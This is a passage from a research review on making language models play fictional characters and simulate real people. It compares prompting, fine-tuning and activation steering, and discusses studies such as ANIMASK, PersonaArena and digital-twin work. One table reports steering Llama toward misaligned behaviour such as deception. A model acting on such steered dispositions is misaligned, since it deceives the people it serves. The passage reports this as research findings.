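| Gemma 2 2B, steering | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

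Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest traits, but its average lead comes entirely from agreeableness. Across the other four traits, prompting averages 0.73 in both models, while fine-tuning averages 0.68 in one and 0.70 in the other. The classifier also came from the earlier project that supplied the fine-tuning data, which if anything should favour the LoRAs. It remains unexplained why prompting works less well for agreeableness. Openness barely changed under any method because the models already sounded open, so their scores had little room to rise.

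The methods differed more in how much they lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Prompting lowered Gemma's accuracy by 6 to 8 points, fine-tuning by up to 15, and steering by up to 45. In Llama, prompting and fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most 4 points.

Prompting did better still in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), which tested emotions as well as personality traits in four models. Prompts with a few examples were the most effective method overall. When Llama 3.1 8B had to show an assigned emotion in open-ended writing, the best prompt succeeded 87% of the time, SFT 74% and DPO 58%. The training data may partly explain why SFT did worse than prompting, since the SFT model learned from everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone.

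The same experiment also produced the reverse of the gap in *The Personality Illusion*, where prompted models described a trait without acting on it. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, prompting scored 100% and SFT 47%. The fine-tuned model often wrote like an angry person but then didn't choose "anger". Training a model on how people sound evidently doesn't necessarily teach it to describe itself.

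### Whether the traits fit together

Personality traits are correlated in people. Someone high in neuroticism, for example, tends to score lower on the other four traits. A model that plays one trait convincingly may still combine it with others in a way that few people do.

Li and colleagues measured this with questionnaire answers from about 619,000 people. They calculated how strongly each pair of traits correlates in people and in each version of the model, then took the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tables of correlations. This distance was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for SFT. Each five-by-five table has 20 entries off the diagonal, so the typical error in a correlation was about 0.47 for prompting and 0.35 for SFT.

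SFT therefore gave a more human combination of traits, though still a rough one. This is perhaps the best evidence in *BIG5-CHAT* that training adds something a prompt can't easily supply, because nobody told the model how the traits should go together. The evidence is thin, though, because the figures come from models given one trait at a time, with only ten trait settings per method.

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tried to induce all five traits at once. They fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 student essays, each labelled high or low on every trait. They used SFT for all five models and also two kinds of preference training for the open ones. They then checked whether a model's questionnaire answers matched its assigned profile, for all 32 combinations of high and low.

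Training made the answers roughly 15–33% less variable, but no version matched more than 3 of the 32 profiles, and chance alone would give 1. Gemma 7B matched 3 before training and only 1 or 2 afterwards.

Rajput and colleagues argue that scores for single traits overstate success, and arithmetic supports this. If a model gets each of five traits right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets the whole profile right with probability p⁵. An accuracy of 80% per trait then becomes 33% for the whole profile, and 60% becomes 8%. Consistent with this, the interviews in *InCharacter* matched far more single traits than whole profiles.

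The near-chance result should be read with some caution, however. The questionnaire prompt also named the target profile, so the untrained models were in effect being prompted, and they failed too. Elsewhere a single line of prompt easily shifts such scores, so something about this set-up probably made the task harder than usual. The training essays were also unguided streams of thought, which are a poor source for some traits. In one, a student describes a wild night out and longs to leave home, where every outing brings questions. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classed this as extraversion, although the student's own label was low, because it treated the student's wishes as evidence of personality.

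### Steering as a rival method

Activation steering needs neither a description in the prompt nor new weights. Researchers run the model on texts that express a trait and on texts that express its opposite, and average the internal activations for each set. Half the difference between the two averages gives a direction v. While the model writes, a program changes each activation h to

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Several directions can act together, and a developer can turn α up or down during a conversation, which is hard to do with a word like "slightly" in a prompt.

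Choosing α is the main practical difficulty. Maiya and colleagues had to tune it by hand and chose 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. When asked about vaccines, their Llama steered towards sarcasm produced a rant in capitals with dozens of words strung together by hyphens.

Earlier searches tried only a few fixed values of α and could miss the best one. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) measured α in units of half the distance between the two averages, so that a value of 1 is comparable across layers. They then raised α until the text stopped being fluent.

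With this calibration, steering beat an established prompting method in 11 of 14 models, by 4–16%, when the models described what they would do in everyday situations. Combining prompting and steering beat either one alone in 13 of the 14. Blas and Ferrara had also worked on the 2025 study in which prompting did better. The classifier that scored the answers was trained on the same statements used to produce the steering directions, which probably helped steering. The steered models' traits also correlated with one another differently than human traits do.

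In their own illustration, they asked Llama for an essay on *Finding Nemo* and switched to steering with a "sadism" direction partway through. The prose stayed fairly fluent, but Marlin, the anxious father who crosses an ocean to find his son, became a manipulator who enjoys the boy's suffering. Steering had changed the tone of everything the model wrote, regardless of who Marlin is.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found the same weakness on a larger scale. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with those from a short persona prompt. An LLM judge scored each answer out of 100 for how well it showed the target behaviour.

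| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for dispositions but did far worse for people. Bas and Novak suggest that a steering direction can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts that make up an identity. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question (averaging 44, against about 80 with prompting) and less coherent (49 against 88). Bas and Novak steered at only one layer of one model, and a calibrated search like Blas and colleagues' might do better, but a better α still wouldn't supply facts such as what Marie Curie discovered.

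Mara would have the same problem. A steering direction might make her drier or prouder, but it can't supply the missed birthdays, and it affects everything she says, whether to Tom or to strangers.

### From adjectives to people

Almost all the traits in these comparisons are simple, which is why a classifier can detect them and a few thousand examples can teach them. *Acting Technique* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tested 11 models, some prompted and some fine-tuned, on seven specific characters with different personalities and backgrounds. Performance depended mainly on the model's own personality and the character's, and models did badly when they knew too little about the character. A model that shared a character's personality was not reliably better at playing it. Someone choosing a model to play Mara therefore can't simply look for a naturally dry one, and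 would do better to make sure the model knows her history.

Training a model with that history using the *Open Character Training* method would be straightforward to set up. Her constitution could include "When I owe my son an apology, I offer him practical help instead". *Open Character Training* found that constitutions also suppress opposing traits, which gives some reason to hope this would work. But the statement applies to one listener in one kind of situation, while the paper's 11 personas behave in much the same way with everybody. The largest model in the paper also had only 8 billion parameters, and the gain in a much larger model could be smaller, since KuaiRP's training stopped helping once the starting model was good enough.

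The training method itself also depends on prompting, because the small model learns to play Mara from the prompted larger model. If the larger model's Mara apologises to Tom, editing a prompt afterwards may not remove the apology from the small model's version.

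## What a description of a complex character leaves out

Prompting and fine-tuning usually both start from a description of the character, and the model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. A word like "sarcastic" leaves out little because it determines the tone of almost every reply. Words like "proud" and "gentle" determine much less, especially when they describe the same character.

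### Ten traits and forty-five conflicts

A list of traits leaves out which one takes priority when two conflict, in which situations, and why. Suppose Mara's profile calls her proud, gentle, patient, witty, private, practical, stubborn, loyal, honest and generous. These ten traits form 45 pairs, and any pair can conflict. Honesty conflicts with gentleness when a frightened woman in a waiting room asks Mara what her scan probably means. Pride conflicts with loyalty when Tom needs a favour from a surgeon Mara despises.

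Ranking the traits would help only a little, because no single ranking fits Mara, whose gentleness outweighs her pride with strangers but not with Tom. Ten traits form 45 pairs, so a writer who distinguished just five kinds of situation would have to make 45 × 5 = 225 decisions about which trait prevails. Most of those conflicts would never come up in a story. Novelists don't write the decisions down either, but their readers can infer them from scenes. A model that has only the list will tend to do whatever people with those traits usually do in its training text.

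The list also doesn't give the reasons for a character's behaviour. A "proud" woman might avoid apologising for a missed birthday because she thinks she did nothing wrong, or because she is too ashamed to talk about it. If Tom then tells her that he forgives her, she will be insulted in the first case and may have to leave the room in the second.

### Personality as if-then patterns

Trait theorists had a similar problem with real people. A student who is more conscientious than her classmates in the library may be no more conscientious than they are in the dormitory, and decades of studies found that people's behaviour was only weakly consistent across situations. The standard solution was to average over many situations, as in McAdams's defence of traits. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) compare these averages to climate. Knowing that San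 Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it isn't enough to predict the weather in either city on a given day.

Averaging also removes what is distinctive about Mara. If a reader rates her gentleness at 9 out of 10 with strangers and 3 with Tom, and she spends half her scenes with each, her average is 6. A woman who is moderately gentle with everybody could have the same average.

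Mischel and Shoda proposed that personality also shows in stable patterns of the form "if A, she does X, but if B, she does Y". Their main evidence came from a summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child reacted to teasing or a friendly approach from another child, and to praise, a warning or a punishment from an adult. The researchers then compared each reaction with the camp's norm for that situation.

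Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, in response to friendly approaches. A single score for aggression would hide this difference.

To test whether such patterns were more than chance, the researchers split each child's observations into two sets and correlated the patterns in the two. If behaviour depended only on a child's general level of aggression and the usual effect of each situation, the rest would be noise and the correlation would average zero. It averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk.

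One trait and a description of the scene clearly aren't enough to work out what a person will do. McCrae and Costa's view is that traits plus the scene should be enough, and several traits in combination might still explain some of the patterns. The correlations are also modest. More recently, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* supported the basic idea by finding that people differ in how strongly, and even in which direction, their view of a situation correlates with their behaviour at that moment.

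Mischel and Shoda's theory of what produces these patterns has weaker support, but it is still useful to a writer. In their theory, a situation sets off a chain of reactions inside a person: how she interprets it, what she expects, feels and wants, and what she knows how to do. People differ in how these are connected.

### Mara meets her son

Suppose Tom is standing in Mara's kitchen and mentions his tenth birthday. One version of the chain would be:

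| Step | Mara's reaction |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | He is asking her to account for herself. |
| Expectation | An apology will sound cheap, and he will leave. |
| Feeling | Shame |
| Goal | To keep him in the kitchen |
| Skills | She is good at repairs and has no practice at this. |
| Behaviour | "Have you had the boiler looked at?" |

Suppose Tom says the same thing while running a high fever. Mara now sees him as a patient, and she is good with patients. She might look for the thermometer while gently telling him that she remembers the birthday. Her ten traits and the topic haven't changed.

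The profile in Mara's persona prompt contains one if-then rule: when she owes Tom an apology, she offers practical help instead. The rule covers the kitchen scene but leaves the condition behind it unclear. Mara apologises at once for denting a neighbour's fence, so she doesn't find every apology hard. Her difficulty could be with Tom in particular or with anyone whose forgiveness she needs, and every line of the profile fits both. If she met the widow of a man who died on her operating table, she would apologise in the first case and offer to carry the widow's shopping in the second.

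Mischel and Shoda defined situations by their psychological features, such as criticism or a lack of attention, instead of by place or activity. These features occur in many settings, so a pattern tied to them can predict behaviour in a new setting. Role-play profiles seldom describe behaviour this way. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) applies Mischel and Shoda's theory to language models and criticises existing personalisation methods for assuming that traits are static.

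### The argument of *Operation Veja*

In *Operation Veja*, Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026) argue that none of the usual sources of role-play material show a character weighing one value against another. They had tried to build a model of Makise Kurisu, a neuroscientist from the Japanese series *Steins;Gate*, whose intellectual curiosity clashes with her guardedness around people. The chatbots they built reacted to the user but never seemed curious or torn.

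Some researchers argue that retrieval suits facts, but that a person's values are too numerous and interdependent to store as separate entries. They give the example of someone who relaxes her professional standards because she finds the person in front of her attractive. A model given a list of values learns to apply each one as a separate formula. For example, a character described as open with strangers blurts out her thoughts when the situation calls for tact.

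Dialogue from novels omits a character's reasoning and tends to leave her childhood to the narration, so a model trained on the spoken lines doesn't learn to connect her present behaviour with her past. Synthetic dialogue is limited by the model that writes it. Liu and colleagues think such a model will favour one of a character's values over another, so a scientist who wants both to share her knowledge and to stay guarded becomes either rude or far too open.

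The criticism of value lists is the most convincing of these because it follows from the 45 pairs. The criticism of novels applies less to CoSER, which includes some private thoughts. The claim about synthetic dialogue is the boldest. Liu and colleagues write that no current model can resolve such conflicts, but they don't test this directly, and models have improved since.

They propose that writers describe a character's values, experiences, judgments and abilities (VEJA) and how these are connected. Experiences shape values, values and experiences produce judgments, and abilities affect how the character expresses them. For example, someone who went to court over a contract is now sceptical of handshake deals. In Mara's case, the experience might be a string of broken promises to be home by six, and the judgment that Tom has heard enough words from her. These details give a model more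 to reason from than the word "proud". But a VEJA profile is also a finite description, so it has the same enumeration problem that Liu and colleagues find in retrieval.

The VEJA pilot study doesn't show whether the scheme works. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a ten-day story timeline to write conversations between Kurisu and 20 users. Fifteen human writers received the same timeline plus a VEJA profile, and each wrote a conversation with her. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared 100 random pairs without knowing who had written what. It preferred the human writing 43 times and the synthetic writing 28 times, with 29 ties.

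Liu and colleagues call this a significant win rate. Without the ties, the human writing won 43 of 71 comparisons, or 61%. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten (two-sided binomial test, p ≈ 0.10), so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The source of the ties is also unclear, since the judge's published instructions were to answer A or B.

Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because people wrote one set with the VEJA profile and Gemini wrote the other without it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the difference between human and machine writing, but argue that the framework made the human writing so good. Testing that would require human writers without the profile, or Gemini with it. They also did not train a model on either set.

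The judge's published explanations are another reason for doubt. One synthetic conversation lost because Kurisu isn't known to speak Chinese and another because it was sexually aggressive, faults that have little to do with balancing values.

### When one trait takes over

*PersonaArena* provides better evidence that models favour one trait. It tests models on ordinary people instead of famous characters. It started with 681,000 posts by 19,000 bloggers and used a language model to replace private details and infer 1,000 profiles, each with a short narrative and a list of personality traits, values, interests and experiences. One profile describes a dancer who wants to cut her long hair but fears losing part of herself.

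For each profile, a program invents an everyday scene with two or three other people. The model being tested plays the main character, and the scene usually runs until that character has revealed enough of her background, personality, values, interests and experiences. Judges then score the scene from 1 to 5 on eight measures. The developers ran 18 models through the same ten profiles. These are some of the results:

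| Model | Knowledge | Behaviour | Emotional expression | Personality | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.43 | 3.85 | 3.65 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.37 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 4.04 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.42 | 3.77 | 3.73 | 4.19 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.37 | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.96 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.67 | 3.11 | 3.07 | 3.37 | 3.09 |

All 18 models scored higher on knowing the character's background than on behaving like the character. Larger models generally did better, but the difference between the top two is too small to mean much. The judges' overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, but their scores for whether behaviour was coherent over time correlated at only 0.42.

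The developers also trained Qwen3-8B on the best-scoring scenes, then on pairs of better and worse ones. The trained model scored higher than GPT-4.1 on *PersonaArena*, but its training scenes had been chosen using the same kind of judging. On PersonaGym, its score rose from 3.66 to 4.09, still below GPT-4.1's 4.28.

Two of the worst-played characters show how the stronger models fail, which the averages don't reveal. Caleb Black is a 25-year-old bank clerk who can't decide between two phones. His profile describes him as hesitant, rational, impulsive and concerned about others' opinions. When GPT-5.1 plays him, he asks which phone will look better when he pulls it out at work and whether colleagues will think he "cheaped out", but he hardly considers whether either phone is any good.

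In one scene, Henry Long, a thoughtful and hesitant supermarket owner, is choosing tyres. When GPT-5.1 plays him, Henry picks a set by the second round and spends the rest of the scene demanding to know when his car will be ready. At one point he angles his body to block another customer. Qwen3-32B's Henry keeps taking the same leather-bound notebook out of his pocket.

*PersonaArena* concludes that strong models exaggerate one salient trait and have more trouble with ordinary indecision than with drama. In a more emotional scene, a woman's former love approaches her in a garden. GPT-5.1 had her ask whether he ever read the letter she left with his sister, which the paper considers a success. The smallest Qwen model had her ask twice whether she was being too quiet about her past.

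This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few scenes that the researchers picked as illustrations. They didn't test the same character in both a dramatic scene and a dull one. The test may also encourage exaggeration, because it rewards rich interaction, and a character who is quietly indecisive about tyres doesn't provide much of it.

Part of Caleb's failure comes from his profile. Besides "concerned about others' opinions", it lists others' approval among his values, social validation among his interests and social pressure among his experiences, but it calls him "rational" only once. GPT-5.1 did follow the profile, which doesn't specify how much approval should count when he is comparing batteries. Similarly, if Mara's profile mentions her pride under three headings, the model may make her haughty even when she is talking about the boiler.

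### Checking descriptions against real people

Nobody can check what an invented character would really have done. For a real person, researchers can build a simulation from what the person has told them and compare its answers with the person's own.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much a description of a person could predict. In datasets where people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony, information about the raters (mostly demographics, sometimes attitudes and habits) explained at most 10.6% of the variation in their ratings. In a survey on the 2012 US presidential election, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how people voted.

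Language models predicted people's answers better when the description contained more relevant information. The best model captured 81% of the variation that a simple statistical model could explain from the same facts, so its predictions were limited largely by information missing from the descriptions. A person's age, education and politics help very little in predicting whether she finds an email rude, though they help a good deal in predicting her vote.

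Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried much richer descriptions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also wrote a short description of themselves, answered surveys and played economic games for real money. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person's answers are. The study first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the researchers later reran it with Claude Opus 5.5.

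| Information given to the model | Social survey answers matched | Correlation for Big Five traits | Average error in economic games (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Person's own short description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

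The researchers removed the questions being tested, along with close duplicates, from the survey material. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the social survey, so the short self-descriptions added almost nothing there. Simulations built from these descriptions also matched a demographic stereotype of the person more often than they matched the person, by 15.6 percentage points. This is discouraging for anyone writing a one-paragraph persona prompt. Simulations built from interviews and surveys combined matched the person more often than the stereotype, by 3.6 points.

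None of this helped with the economic games, in which people decide how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. No simulation did clearly better than assuming everyone makes the average choice. The simulated players too strongly favoured whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value without showing how those values affect their behaviour under different incentives. An if-then pattern would supply that information.

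Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results from even more material. They built simulations of particular people, called "digital twins", from each person's answers to over 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Most of the results came from GPT-4.1.

Twins built from full profiles were 74.8% accurate, where 100% is an exact match with the person's answer and a miss by half the scale counts as 50%. Twins built from 14 demographic facts reached 74.6%, and a model that knew nothing about the person reached 73.4%. The full profiles did raise the correlation between twins and people, from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full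 twins 3 and 5. The full twins rank the two people correctly but are still one point off for each.

The full twins answered more like the model with no profile than like the people they represented. The correlations were also lower on questions where one answer was more socially desirable. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

Park and colleagues' combined simulations, by contrast, resembled the real person more than they resembled a generic one. The newer Claude model may explain some of this, but the information the simulations used was probably also a closer match to the test. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the social survey questions and a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Five hundred answers about personality and spending are less useful for predicting someone's view of a hiring algorithm.

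Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, also found that people's digital twins are too sensible. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. Across the five models with reported figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. Most of the models tested reproduced five to seven of the 16 effects found in human participants, though one newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11.

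Mara's evasion is not sensible either. She wants her son back, and a model that reasons well from that wish will have her apologise. The model's own caution when making decisions may also lead it to write an apology.

### What a longer profile adds

The studies of real people suggest that writing a longer description helps up to a point. Richer material improved predictions of opinions and traits, made simulated people less alike and reduced stereotyping. A longer profile of Mara would mean fewer invented facts and give her more to talk about.

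But the relevance of the material matters more than its length. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the simulations still matched 67.1% of the survey answers and kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Peng and colleagues replaced the 500 answers with a summary a tenth as long and got very similar results. Zhang and Ma found that using only the information most relevant to a personality questionnaire worked nearly as well as using all of it.

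Making a profile longer can also do harm if a model writes it, as is often the case with long profiles. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that bias increases as more model-written material goes into a persona. This may be because the extra text contains more of what the model would have assumed anyway.

*ArcANE* gives the clearest example of detail that helps a model play a fictional character. It traces how characters from novels change, divides each change into phases, and notes the events behind it. It then asks models how a character would act in the same situation at different points in the story. For example, a former bully contacts Harry Potter ten years later and asks for help. The Harry of the first book refuses, while the Harry of the fifth is ready to forgive.

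Six models answered such questions with different kinds of background, including chapter summaries and retrieved passages. An account of the character's development up to that point worked best for every model, scoring 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100 higher than the next best kind. The advantage was larger in situations unlike those in the novel, where there is no similar scene to retrieve. The test favours this kind of background, because the researchers based the reference answers on similar accounts. However, they found that the format alone did not help and that the account had to describe the character's development correctly.

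Fifty more facts about Mara, such as the name of her hospital and how she takes her tea, would make her more enjoyable to talk to but wouldn't determine what she says to the widow. The sentence "She apologises easily unless she needs to be forgiven" would, and it covers the neighbour's fence, the missed birthday and the death on the operating table. It leaves open what she does if Tom forgives her before she says anything.

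## How much of a character's behaviour comes from the model itself

However good Mara's profile is, her behaviour also depends on the model playing her, because every model has default behaviour that it would show without a profile. If she asks Tom about the boiler, the question may come from the profile, or the model might have written something similar without it. A fidelity score can't distinguish these cases, because the reply is in character in both. *ANIMASK* distinguishes them by removing the profile just before a choice and having the model choose again.

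### Forty stories stopped partway

They chose 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese scripts for short dramas. They tested six models on every story, for example by asking them to fill in a hidden name or continue the text, and kept only stories that no model seemed to have memorised. This guards against the memorisation that may inflate scores on LifeChoice.

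The researchers froze each story between 50% and 70% of the way through and had GPT-5.6 Sol turn everything before that point into a simulated world. The character profiles are much fuller than most. Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that pumped its lake dry, has eight lasting traits, eight rules for how she behaves in particular circumstances, ten turning points from her past, and lists of the things only she knows and the skills she lacks. She also has a long-term motivation and a current goal, which the model can rewrite as the story goes on.

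GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus each played the main characters in all forty stories. The program did not steer the plot. GPT-5.6 Sol chose which character acted next and what resulted from each action, and it played the minor characters. A replay ended when the central conflict was resolved, when every character's goal was settled, when two rounds in a row brought no real change, or when it ran out of rounds.

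An LLM judge then scored each replay and the author's original continuation on several seven-point scales. Scores for how close the central conflict was to being settled rose by 3.05 points on average in the originals and by less than one point in the replays. In one script, someone offers a secretary a deal that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and the two are engaged two years later. None of the six models had her accept or refuse the deal.

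On the scale for settling the conflict, 39 of the 40 originals (98%) scored 6 or 7, compared with 44 of the 240 replays (18%). Only 7 replays ended with a goal achieved, but that is a different measure, so comparing it with the 39 originals would exaggerate the gap. Another 118 replays came to a standstill, and 102 ran out of rounds while the story was still moving, so some of those 102 might eventually have reached an ending.

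The researchers describe the replays as flatter and cooler than the originals. The coolness comes mainly from the Chinese scripts, whose originals end warmly. "Flatter" describes the short stories better than the scripts. By the end, the replayed scripts were more eventful than their originals, presumably because the conflict was still going on. The clearest similarity among the six models is that they don't finish the story.

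### Removing the profile at each choice

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified 3,846 decision points in the finished replays, where a character made a choice with consequences, such as whether to steal or to forgive someone. It labelled each act by how forceful the character was.

| Label | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Yield | Gives way, or drops a claim or plan |
| Hold | Waits, watches or puts off acting |
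| Press | Pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating |
| Oppose | Openly challenges, accuses or refuses someone |
| Cross | Uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

The judge also read the profile and the situation, without seeing the act, and named the label that the profile called for. It could add a neighbouring label if the profile clearly supported one. Finally, the researchers replaced the profile with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the same model act again. The model still had the character's name, location and factual memories, and everything that had happened so far.

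In one of the English stories, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job at Lady Isolde's manor and want to be paid and leave. In GPT-5.5's replay, Isolde has a servant bar the front door and orders the two into separate rooms. Caspar's profile puts solidarity with his companions above his own comfort, so the judge decided that the profile called for "oppose". Caspar refused to leave Nell when the model was given his profile, but without it he walked towards the foyer as ordered while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press".

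The researchers summarise such comparisons with two measures. If y is the label of the act in the replay, y⁰ the label without the profile, and I the set of labels that the profile supports, then

adherence = P(y is in I)

efficacy = P(y is in I, and y⁰ ≠ y).

Caspar's refusal counts towards both. Had he refused without the profile as well, it would have counted towards adherence only.

The main analysis covers 2,824 decisions by characters who had stayed in character when interviewed. Adherence ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, and efficacy ranged from 0.07 for Gemini to 0.18 for DeepSeek. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the profile already supported the model's default action. In the rest, the character's action followed the profile 54–68% of the time in five models and 36% of the time in Gemini.

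High adherence is weak evidence that a profile affects a character's behaviour. "Press" was the call in 53% of the decisions, so a character who pressed every time would score at least 0.53.

Efficacy has the opposite fault of understating the profile's effect, because the model wrote the earlier part of the replay with the profile in place. If Caspar has spent twelve rounds protecting Nell, the model can infer his loyalty from the transcript after the profile is removed. The researchers prove that, under two assumptions, the share of choices the profile changed is at least the efficacy and at most the adherence. For GPT-5.5, that share could be anywhere from 17% to 86%. Their headline claim that the profile changes fewer than one choice in five is too strong, because one in five is near the bottom of that range.

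The labels are also coarse. An apology to Tom and an offer to change his tyres could both count as "press", and efficacy would then not measure Mara's most important choice.

### The persona's call and the model's willingness

The researchers interpret these results with a formula:

π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) · w(a | h).

Here π is the probability that the model produces act a, given the character's profile c and the history h. The first factor, q, is how strongly the profile calls for the act. The second, w, is the model's willingness, or how readily it produces the act regardless of the character. The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be scaled to add up to 1.

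Suppose Tom has been drinking at Mara's house and, after a quarrel, gets up to drive home. Her profile says that when someone is in danger she acts first and explains later. With invented numbers, her options might look like this:

| Act | q | w | q × w | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the keys from his coat while he isn't looking | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 24% |
| She offers to drive him | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 60% |
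| She says goodnight and lets him go | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 16% |

The profile favours taking the keys over offering a lift by two to one, but the offer is still more likely because the model produces it five times as readily. The profile would have to favour the keys by more than five to one to reverse that, and no profile could if w were zero for taking the keys. Without a profile, q is the same for every act, so the probabilities equal w (10%, 50% and 40%). Offering to drive is also in character for Mara, so a reader wouldn't notice that the profile favoured a bolder act.

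The formula explains little by itself, because some choice of q and w will fit any set of probabilities. The substantive claim is that w is the same for every character. If so, the same kinds of act will be rare in every story, which would explain why forty unrelated stories went the same way. The researchers use the formula to interpret their labels, but they don't estimate q or w, or directly check that w is the same for different characters.

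### Caution or moderation

They conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. The table gives percentages for all six models combined. The figures for stronger acts are 100 minus the other two outcomes.

| Profile's call | Share of decisions | Weaker act | Matching act | Stronger act | Match without the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5 | 0 | 67 | 33 | 59 |
| Hold | 6.8 | 3 | 69 | 28 | 66 |
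| Press | 52.9 | 3 | 86 | 11 | 80 |
| Oppose | 18.3 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 70 |
| Cross | 17.5 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 66 |

Characters acted more mildly than their profiles called for at 20% of the points where the profile called for crossing a line, and at 3% or fewer of the points where it called for one of the three mildest levels of action. GPT-5.5's characters held back the most, crossing the line at 64% of the points where their profiles called for it, compared with 79–87% for the other models.

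Part of this pattern is built into the scale. "Cross" is the strongest label, so any miss when the profile specifies it must be weaker, while any miss from "yield", the weakest label, must be stronger. When the profile specified giving way or waiting, the characters did something stronger about three times in ten. Across all the calls, acts were stronger than the profile specified about 10% of the time and weaker about 7% of the time.

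With a profile, the models look more moderate than cautious, since they make both meek and ruthless characters less extreme. Mistakes by the judge would have a similar effect, because it can only misread an extreme call as a milder one. The models' caution is clearer without a profile, where the default act was weaker than the call at one decision in six and stronger at one in ten.

This matters for explaining the unfinished stories because conflicts often end when somebody gives way. By the thirteenth round at Isolde's manor, she is giving orders, Caspar is refusing them, the servant is blocking the door, and nobody is closer to leaving. A reluctance to back down could stall a story as much as a reluctance to act, and *ANIMASK* doesn't test which of the two kept the stories from ending.

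### Why a good interview doesn't predict a choice

Isolde's profile places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude Sonnet 5 played her, she said so in every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits. But when she then faced a decision where the profile called for force, she chose something more cautious, as the model also did without her profile.

This may be because describing a ruthless act is itself an act, with its own value of w in the formula. A model may readily have Mara tell an interviewer that she would take Tom's keys, but rarely write the scene in which she takes them.

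Across the six models, the rank correlation between a character's interview score for traits and its efficacy was between −0.22 and +0.09. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are unrelated, because trait scores averaged 93 to 96, which leaves little variation to correlate with efficacy. Efficacy also depends on the model's default behaviour, so a gentle character played perfectly by a gentle model would have an efficacy near zero.

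Adherence is a better test of whether knowing the character helps. In four of the six models, the characters set aside for failing the interviews followed their profiles at least as often as those who passed. They did clearly worse only in GPT-5.5 (0.77 against 0.86) and DeepSeek (0.80 against 0.86). Knowing the character seems to help a little in some models and not at all in others.

### What the simulation may have added

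Profiles did push characters to act. In five of the models, acts with a profile averaged 0.12 to 0.23 of a step higher on the five-step scale than acts without one. Gemini's difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

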